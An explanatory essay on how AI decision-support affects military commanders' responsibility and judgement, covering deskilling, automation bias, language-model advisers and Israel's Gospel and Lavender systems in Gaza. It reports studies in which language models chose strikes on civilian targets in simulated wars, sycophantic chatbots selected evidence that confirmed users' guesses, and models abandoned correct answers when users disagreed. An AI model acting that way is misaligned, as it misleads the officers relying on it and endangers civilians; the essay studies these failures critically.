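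Operators can also take too much of the blame for failures they did not fully control, a position that Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". The crew of the USS Vincennes, who misread accurate data about an airliner, may be an example. The designers had made the data easy to misread. Cummings points out that the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to calculate it from successive readings during combat.

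A commander who uses AI could therefore feel less responsible than they should and still be blamed more than they deserve. Reminding them that they are accountable addresses only the first problem. Addressing the second requires giving them the information and time to make the decision themselves.

### Guilt and moral injury

Less guilt is not always bad. Moral injury is the lasting psychological harm that can follow when someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. *A Taste of Armageddon* examines whether autonomous weapons could spare soldiers this harm by relieving them of killing, and whether armed forces would then be obliged to use such weapons. With a decision-support system, a person still makes the decision, but a moral buffer might soften the decision's effect on them.

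A buffer against guilt would protect a careless officer as well as one who acted rightly in a terrible situation. Guilt, or the expectation of it, gives people a reason to look again before they act. Scientific American reports on experiments with thousands of participants in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI. Cheating is very different from approving a strike, and delegating a task differs from receiving advice, but the result does suggest that involving a machine can weaken people's restraint.

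AI could also make moral injury worse. An officer who barely examined an AI-generated flag may learn months later that the resulting strike killed a family. They might then feel guilty about the deaths and about how little thought they gave the decision.

The closest evidence concerns drone crews. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on their psychological distress, treats moral injury as one of the core mechanisms of that distress. Distance and screens have evidently not made these crews immune to it, which counts against a simple version of the moral buffer. But a drone operator watches the strike through a camera, while a commander may see only a file and a casualty estimate.

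Direct evidence is missing on whether AI advice would prevent, delay or add to moral injury among the analysts and commanders who use it. The review's idea of "digital moral trauma" is a theoretical proposal about people who fight through machines, and Salatino's team measured agency and responsibility in a simulation, not lasting distress.

### The argument for moral deskilling

A commander may also become a worse judge over time, even if each piece of advice is good. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, gives the main argument for this, which draws on Aristotle:

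1. Acting well in war requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and respond to it. Rules cannot fully specify this in advance.
2. People develop it only by making such decisions repeatedly, learning from their mistakes and getting correction from those who already have it.
3. Automation takes over the decisions, or leaves people to supervise them too quickly for serious reflection.
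4. Soldiers therefore lose their moral skill, and new recruits may never acquire it.

If the argument is right, keeping a human in the loop is less of a safeguard than it seems. Overruling a machine well requires experience of making the same kind of decision, which the people overseeing it would no longer get. The first generation of approvers might be excellent because they learned the work without AI. Vallor thinks the loss of skill would matter even if the machines made better decisions.

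Much of the 2013 argument concerns autonomous weapons, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply it to AI decision-support systems. They argue that people form habits whether or not they reflect, so an officer who keeps accepting recommendations is practising deference. They also think avoiding AI is no solution, because an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

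Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputes the second step. If soldiers could learn moral skill only in war, most would see too little combat to learn it, and civilians would have no standing to judge what armies do. Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson came from a family that had denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. That upbringing may explain his courage as well as any military experience does. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what military institutions can do.

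The objection is strong for cases like My Lai, where a decent person needs no special training to see that something is terribly wrong. It is weaker for judgements of proportionality, because civilian life gives people little practice in weighing eleven expected deaths against the destruction of a rocket launcher, or in noticing what a casualty estimate has left out.

Another reply is that AI could improve moral skill by freeing people's attention. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, accepts that computers have moved many workers from mindless tasks to more demanding ones. She suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield or give soldiers feedback on their decisions, and describes such possibilities as rich but underrealised. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled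 Systems*, treat judgement as a finite resource. On that view, officers who use less of it on routine work should have more left for hard cases.

Whether this happens depends on how a headquarters uses the time that the software saves. If the software cuts the work on each target from three hours to one, an officer who still handles one target has two more hours to think about it. If the headquarters gives the officer three targets instead, the officer has no extra time and must consider the lives at stake in all three.

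Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question, but no study appears to have measured it in soldiers, and Dobos and colleagues still present it as a concern. Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that martial virtues still matter in remote warfare. This is encouraging, but it does not show how years of AI advice affect judgement.

A proper test would randomly assign officers to plan with or without AI for several months, then give everyone new cases to plan without AI. Scoring their value judgements would be difficult because competent officers disagree. Researchers could more easily count how many officers noticed that a fact was missing, such as who lived next door to the target.

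### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

Some of the closest experimental evidence comes from civilians doing an invented medical task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at images of tissue samples and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most samples but was always wrong about one type, in which the cells were split 40 to 60.

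In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two online experiments then tested what happened when the advice stopped. The table shows how often participants misclassified the misleading samples.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI first, then none (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
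| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI first, then none (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI first, then AI (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the error rate was 29 percentage points higher while people had the AI, and still 13 points higher after it was removed. In the third, the error rate barely fell when the AI was removed. People who had used the AI also tended to repeat its mistake on new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no right answer.

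Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some. People also varied widely in how much they copied the AI. After the AI was withdrawn, the error rate averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some people made the AI's mistake most of the time and others hardly ever.

Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned the AI's error as if it were a rule, or may have been slow to start looking carefully again. Neither explanation amounts to moral deskilling, and the task had no moral content. Because the second phase came straight after the first, the results don't show how long the effect lasts. They also don't show whether soldiers would be susceptible.

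If the effect carries over to targeting, it would weaken human review. Review is most useful when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the machine's. An analyst who had spent a year using software that mistook an unusual walk for a threat might make the same mistake when checking a case without it. The analyst's agreement with the software would then look like independent confirmation.

The third experiment also tested whether letting people practise alone before giving them the AI would protect them. Vicente and Matute expected that it would, but it did not. Participants first judged 40 samples without help, and when the AI began to advise them, their error rate on the misleading samples rose from about 7% to about 37%. An officer's years of experience may offer more protection than 40 samples, but an army that relies on early training without AI should test its officers again once they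 have started using AI.

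## Language models as advisers to military staffs

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives its advice in sentences. Most of the software in the experiments so far gave a verdict, such as "enemy" or "rifle", which a person could accept or reject in a second. A language model can condense forty reports into a paragraph, argue for one plan over another, and respond when an officer asks why. Follow-up questions are useful because a commander can ask whether anyone has checked for civilians. But a paragraph, unlike a label, also involves choices about which facts come first, which are left out and how certain the wording sounds. The answer also depends on how the question is asked, so a user who hints at a conclusion may get an answer that repeats it and gives reasons for it.

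Text from a language model also hides who wrote the original. Commanders learn over time which analysts use "probably" too readily. The computer scientist Morteza Dehghani, quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, warns that language models remove such signals about the author, which readers need when they evaluate information.

### One file, two summaries

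Suppose a staff has six facts about a warehouse (the case is invented):

1. On three nights, a drone filmed trucks unloading long crates.
2. An informant says the crates hold rockets. Two of the informant's last five reports were right.
3. Rockets fired from this district killed four people in a friendly town yesterday.
4. An aid agency listed the warehouse as a food store in April.
5. The drone has flown only at night, and its footage shows nobody at the house next door.
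6. Pictures from eleven days ago show washing lines at that house.

One officer asks a model for the evidence that the warehouse is a rocket store:

> Two sources point to a rocket store at the warehouse. Drone footage shows long crates arriving on three nights, and an informant reports that they contain rockets. Rockets fired from this district killed four people yesterday. The footage shows nobody at the neighbouring house.

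Another officer asks what the staff knows about the warehouse and what it doesn't:

> Trucks have unloaded long crates at the warehouse on three nights, but nobody has seen inside the crates. An informant who was right in two of five earlier reports says they hold rockets. An aid agency listed the building as a food store in April. Older pictures show washing lines next door, so people may live there. The drone has not flown by day.

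Both summaries are accurate, but they leave the commander different things to notice.

| | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the crates | Must ask how reliable the informant is | Told that this is uncertain |
| Possible food store | Must find this out elsewhere | Told |
| People next door | Must ask when the drone flew | Told |
| Danger of waiting | Told | Must remember yesterday's attack |

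The first summary makes a strike look well supported, while the second makes waiting seem to have no downside. A commander who reads only the first could unknowingly neglect the duty to take precautions, since an obvious precaution is to send the drone back in daylight. Links from each sentence to the original report would reveal the informant's record but not the food store, because the first summary doesn't mention it.

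### Which armed forces use them

The United States has the best-documented programme. Its defence department opened a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material, and the ChatGPT version supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. The platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*). That number is weak evidence of how much staff use it for advice on attacks, because much of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. A task force is also using the platform to streamline work in combat formations such as the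 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

Some classified uses of language models are closer to the commander's decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US programmes of this kind. In one, a classified network has hosted Anthropic's Claude since November 2024 for tasks such as summarising intelligence. Another, Thunderforge, is a pilot project for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific that aims to draft operational plans and test them in simulated wargames.

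US forces used Anthropic's tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026, according to Washington Technology, and planners in the Middle East were still using them in March. By then the Pentagon had declared the company's products a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled against that decision in August. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military used it.

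Drinkall notes that Britain has trialled training platforms based on language models and bought intelligence tools from the company Adarga. China has made AI in military planning a national priority, but Drinkall's source for this dates from 2019, before today's chatbots, so it is not evidence that Chinese staffs use them.

### What models choose in a simulated war

Drinkall's benchmark tested three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in an invented air conflict. Each simulation had six anonymous countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The next turn's instructions included a summary of what every country had done. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

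Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which would violate distinction. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and may be lawful to attack. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes a fixed number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital. The harm score is the average over all such strikes that a model chose:

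harm score = total assumed deaths ÷ number of civilian and dual-use strikes

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

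The number of civilian strikes differed reliably only between Llama and Gemini, and the region had no detectable effect on it. In each simulation, six countries chose three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Random choices would produce about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so all three models mostly avoided them.

When the models did strike civilians, they rarely did so only once. Gemini's average of 0.90 means 27 civilian strikes in 30 simulations, and all 27 occurred in just five simulations, an average of more than five each. Llama also averaged about five in the simulations that had any. The models therefore differed mainly in how many simulations included civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes each of those simulations had. Perhaps one country's strike on a hospital, once it appeared in the summary, made another strike seem normal or invited retaliation.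 The experiment did not test this, but the harm scores also rose over time.

These figures describe the models' choices, and no officers took part. Half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group. Newer models have since replaced all three, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are at least two generations behind. Drinkall thinks the risks may persist in models retrained for military use, which is plausible, but only new tests could confirm it.

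An officer would presumably reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. The dual-use strikes are harder to catch, because an officer could reasonably approve some of them and would have to judge whether each one is proportionate. Other benchmarks measure different risks. Drinkall adapted the simulation from work by Rivera and colleagues (2024) on how far models escalate a crisis. Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals, but a model that refused those orders could still suggest strikes on power stations.

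### Accepting answers without checking

Whether bad advice does harm depends on the reader. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

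In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People with access consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

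The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. It was 14.3 percentage points over all the puzzles with wrong advice, but people had opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, the drop among them was:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

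That is still a large effect. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. The confidence ratings suggest that many people didn't notice the errors. Washington Technology says the study shows that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong, but the experiments don't show that.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the time limit followed wrong advice in 72% of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot, compared with 75% for those without it. The deadline made people worse at the puzzles but not noticeably more deferential, which is some evidence against the idea that time pressure by itself increases deference. However, solving a puzzle in 30 seconds is very different from making a decision about a person's life in three minutes.

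In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received money for correct answers and immediate feedback on whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, as the table shows, so payment and feedback may not be a remedy for accepting wrong advice.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
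|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when its advice was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made people reason better, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy at least as much as before. Commanders have much stronger reasons to get an answer right than a small payment, but they seldom learn quickly whether they did.

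The participants were laboratory and online volunteers, not commanders, and anyone could verify the answer to each puzzle with arithmetic. Commanders have more expertise but often cannot check advice this way. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong advice, whereas general attitudes to AI made no detectable difference in the West Point aircraft task. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar link that Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found between crediting ChatGPT with intelligence and accepting its advice.

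AI advice also makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In targeting, "we don't know yet" is often the right answer, because a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how a chatbot can mislead people with true information. Sycophancy is the tendency to produce answers that fit what the user already believes. The 557 online participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They guessed the rule, rated their confidence, and got another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They made three guesses. The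 researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to flatter the user | 11.8% | |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot left people slightly more confident and almost never right. Bayes' rule explains why this can happen even to a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers", and then sees 8-10-12. If the sequence came up by chance and is, for example, ten times as likely under the narrower rule, the odds in favour of that rule become 10 to 1, and a second such sequence makes them 100 to 1. But if the chatbot chose both sequences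 to fit the person's guess, they would have appeared under either rule, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1. Someone who believes the sequences came up by chance will still reach 100 to 1, without making any other mistake. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of longer conversations.

The first summary of the warehouse works in the same way. Its facts are true, but they were selected because the officer asked for evidence of a rocket store. A commander who treats them as a fair sample of the file will become too confident. Removing flattery would not solve this, since the flattering chatbot did no worse than the ordinary one and the damage came from the choice of examples.

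The comparison with random sequences is the strongest result. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. The task was also an abstract, low-stakes game played by volunteers, not commanders. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a separate study of novices solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of the novices' wrong beliefs than a highly sycophantic one.

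### AI as a critic of the plan

Some officers hope that language models will do the opposite and make commanders question their plans. Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, suggests in *Trust but Verify* that models could propose courses of action that planners have overlooked, simulate the enemy's response, and "in theory" act as devil's advocates. On this view, military staffs need such critics because rank and culture often suppress dissent. Perry cites the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed US-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, as a well-known case of excessive consensus. A junior officer worried about promotion may hesitate to tell a general that the warehouse could be full of flour. That worry would not stop a model from raising the possibility, and the model could also suggest a daylight flight or a strike on the trucks once they reach an empty road.

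The Princeton experiment gives this proposal some support. People whose chatbot contradicted them found the rule more than twice as often as those with an ordinary chatbot (14.1% against 5.9%), although the statistical evidence is weak. Random examples worked even better. A critic that always objects also selects its evidence, and a commander may learn to ignore it. It may be more useful to have the model list everything in the file about the warehouse before anyone says what they think the building is.

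An AI critic is also of little use if it backs down when it is right. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. The tests put medical and mathematical questions to older models. If a model did the same on a military staff, a commander who dismissed a sound objection might see the model withdraw it and feel surer than if nobody had objected. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI critic on officers deciding whether to strike.

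Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, propose comparing recommendations from several independently developed AIs. A recommendation would reach the commander if the AIs agreed, and humans would scrutinize any disagreement. The idea comes from field artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations match. Hill and Blair prefer such checks to explanations, which they think can create an illusion of understanding.

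As with a human reviewer, a second system's agreement adds little if both systems relied on the same mistranslated message. Models from different companies may also share tendencies. In Drinkall's simulations, all three models chose dual-use targets at similar rates, so their agreement on bombing a power station might reflect a shared tendency and would not show that the expected civilian harm was acceptable.

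## Gaza: reviewing targets that AI nominated in large numbers

From October 2023, Israeli officers planned strikes in Gaza with the help of two AI decision-support systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) for buildings and Lavender for people. Most of what outsiders know about the officers' role comes from intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to journalists and from the Israeli military. Both say that a person reviewed the targets, but they disagree about how much that person checked. The limits that commanders set on civilian deaths probably did more to determine how many civilians died than the speed of the review did, although public debate has mostly been about speed.

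### What the two systems took in and put out

Gospel is software that serves a targeting directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, they combine drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source material and movement data on individuals and groups. Gospel uses this material to recommend places to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an Israeli investigation based on accounts from seven current and former members of the intelligence community, reports that the recommended targets include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A person looks over each target before an attack, though not necessarily for long, and the target file states how many civilians the strike is likely to kill.

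Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the directorate's AI produced 100 new targets a day in May 2021, whereas the army had sometimes found only 50 a year in Gaza. The table uses +972 Magazine's figures for targets attacked in five campaigns.

| Campaign | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | about 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
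| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Gospel was already in use in 2021, yet the army attacked no faster that year than in 2008 or 2012, so having the software was not enough to raise the pace. It may still have allowed the army to sustain the pace of 2023, because officers who served in 2014 and 2021 recalled running out of valuable targets at 100 to 200 attacks a day. Policy also changed what counted as worth attacking. In the first five days of the 2023 war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. The military says all of these attacks had a legitimate military target, while several of the magazine's sources say the main purpose was to pressure civilians.

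The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six intelligence officers described their work in the war. They said that the software learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but lists features that such a machine might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address.

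The officers described several steps that people carried out after the rating. Someone chose the score at which a person became a potential target. An officer checked that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Officers entered names into tracking software, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a man went home. They then compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit and chose a bomb, usually an unguided one if the man was junior.

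The IDF (2024), Israel's military, published a different account in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026.

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates people as likely militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Who identified junior militants | Lavender, in effect | An analyst, with an intelligence officer's approval |
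| What the reviewer checked | That the person was male | Whether the intelligence showed a lawful target |
| How officers treated civilian harm | They applied a fixed limit | They assessed each strike separately |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its procedures and the officers describe what they did. The military says that an analyst must examine every suggestion, but analysts may not have had time to do so in October 2023. It also refers to the regulations "in force", which may have been different in the first weeks of the war. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the military later said that neither tool can generate targets on its own.

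The officers' account has weaknesses too. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine shared its interviews with the Guardian, so similar stories in the two outlets are not independent confirmation. The officers also gave timelines that are hard to reconcile. One said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two of the war. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that some weeks later the tracking lists expanded to include everyone Lavender had marked. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, acknowledge that writing about secret military systems requires some educated guesswork, which is clearly true of Lavender.

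### 37,000 people at 20 seconds each

A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Lavender flagged 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. He spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and handled dozens a day. If officers had reviewed everyone at that speed, the work would have taken:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

Ten people could review all 37,000 people flagged in two long working days. This estimate is only an illustration, because nobody has said that officers reviewed or attacked all of them. The number flagged kept changing with the chosen score, and the military denies that a list of people to kill existed.

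The calculation suggests that the short reviews were a choice. Even 90 checks of 20 seconds would have taken B. only half an hour a day. Giving each of the 37,000 people a half-hour review would have required 18,500 hours, or about 19 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. That is a lot of work in a war, but not obviously impossible for an army whose targeting directorate alone had hundreds of people. One of the magazine's sources explained the short reviews by saying that, for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

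The officers said that the army trusted Lavender because intelligence personnel had manually checked several hundred of the people it selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. That figure is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, which is what an approver needs to know. It is more useful than the 95% accuracy in the earlier example of a city of 10,000, where most of the people flagged were civilians. If the 90% rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender flagged, about 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas.

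The 90% accuracy rate probably did not hold for everyone Lavender flagged. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". As a hypothetical example, suppose that Lavender flagged 20,000 people at a strict threshold, 90% of them militants, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 people, 60% of them militants. Then 28,200 of the 37,000 people flagged, or 76%, would be militants, and the number wrongly flagged would rise from 2,000 to 8,800. A test at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of the system's accuracy for people it flags only at a lower one.

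Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the certainty needed for an attack should not be treated as a fixed threshold. A commander might reasonably accept more doubt when waiting would be very dangerous. But according to B., the army accepted more doubt because it was short of targets, a reason unrelated to how dangerous a particular man was.

The meaning of "affiliated with Hamas" matters just as much. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the system's training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Other sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Someone can work for a Hamas-run ministry and still be a civilian under international humanitarian law.

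In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf identifies three stages at which a wrong nomination can arise. People can define a lawful target too broadly, the system can wrongly match someone to the definition, or it can follow the wrong person or phone. Wolf argues that precautions are necessary at all three. Listening for a man's voice would catch few of these errors. For example, it would not reveal that a man was a civil defence worker, or that a militant had given his phone to his brother, a kind of mistake B. described as very common.

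### Whether officers trusted Lavender or obeyed orders

An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft says automation bias is clearly a factor in Gaza, whether or not the claim about 20 seconds is true. Some of the officers' statements support this. B. said they checked more at first and stopped once the system seemed right most of the time. He also trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

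But the officers also said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's identification of militants essentially as an order, and that superiors shouted at them, demanding more targets. These statements suggest that pressure explains some of the quick approvals. That would be consistent with the replica experiment, in which Israeli personnel were wary of AI. Training in the limits of AI could correct excessive trust, but it would do little for an officer who already doubts a nomination and lacks the authority to investigate it.

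Senior officers may have had similar doubts. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a later Washington Post investigation, reports that the military's senior ranks debated the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. In the investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the military replied that its tools had made the human-led process more accurate and had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. Collateral damage per strike could fall even if total harm rose, since an army can make each attack somewhat more accurate and carry out many more of them.

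Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to RUSI, nothing indicates that the military had a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use. If it had none, the officers' growing confidence may have had little to do with results, because a strike on the wrong man's home does not necessarily lead to a report of the mistake.

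### How much the limits on civilian deaths mattered

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on any junior militant, and more than 100 in an attack on some senior commanders. One source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths in an attack on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. The military denies applying limits by category and says that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive.

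B. gave the best indication of how such limits affected decisions. He said that after the first week the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The limit later rose again. He did not mention any change in the software or in the time spent on each name, so if he is right, lowering the limit was enough to stop many attacks.

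The table uses an invented example to compare the effects of limits with those of mistaken identity. It assumes that every strike kills the person targeted and a certain number of civilian bystanders, and shows what share of the dead would be civilians.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Every target is a militant | One target in ten is a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
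| 5 | 83% | 85% |
| 15 | 94% | 94% |

If 100 strikes each killed the target and five bystanders, and one target in ten was a civilian, the strikes would kill 510 civilians. Ten wrongly targeted people and 50 bystanders would die in the mistaken strikes. A perfect review of the targets' identities would save those 60 people, or about 12% of the civilians. The other 450 would still die in strikes on real militants, which the review would approve, so better identity checks cannot offset a permissive limit on bystander deaths.

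Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that 83% of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces in Gaza were civilians, according to Israel's own military data as of May 2025. This much-cited statistic does not show that Lavender was often wrong, because the share would be the same if every strike killed one correctly identified militant and five bystanders. The statistic also covers the whole war, including attacks that did not involve AI.

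+972 Magazine contrasts these limits with earlier American practice. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against the Islamic State, said in 2021 that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. For a low-level commander, the usual limit was zero. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says that US officials who analysed Israel's methods saw no violation of international humanitarian law, although they thought Israel was moving closer to autonomy. Their opinion is informed, but it is not a court ruling, and the United States is Israel's ally.

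How well a limit works also depends on the accuracy of the estimate that officers compare with it. In the 2023 investigation, one source said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". The 2024 investigation reports that automated software miscalculated the number of people in each household, and B. said officers did not really count them in the first week. The 2024 account seems more plausible because people were fleeing from one house to another. If the software estimated four people in a house that had taken in another family, an officer could obey a limit of five and still kill a dozen people.

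### Options that never reach the commander

An approver can reject a bad nomination only if something looks wrong with it, and can choose a better option only if it is visible. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes how AI can remove the choice between options, and distinguishes this from automation bias. With automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the AI's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or reject the target that remains.

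Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left through a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head lowered. The system did not recognise him, so it moved that camera's feed down its list, below feeds with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then found him by his uneven walk. The system had not malfunctioned, and doubting the feeds at the top of the list would not have revealed him, because he was on a lower one.

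In Gaza, the most important missing options may have concerned when and where to attack. A man might sleep in a house with nine relatives and walk alone to a workshop every morning. If tracking software alerts an officer only when the man gets home, it offers a strike at the time when an attack would kill the most bystanders. The officer can approve or refuse that strike, and may have good reasons for either, but will not compare it with a strike on the road to the workshop unless someone has set the software to look for him there.

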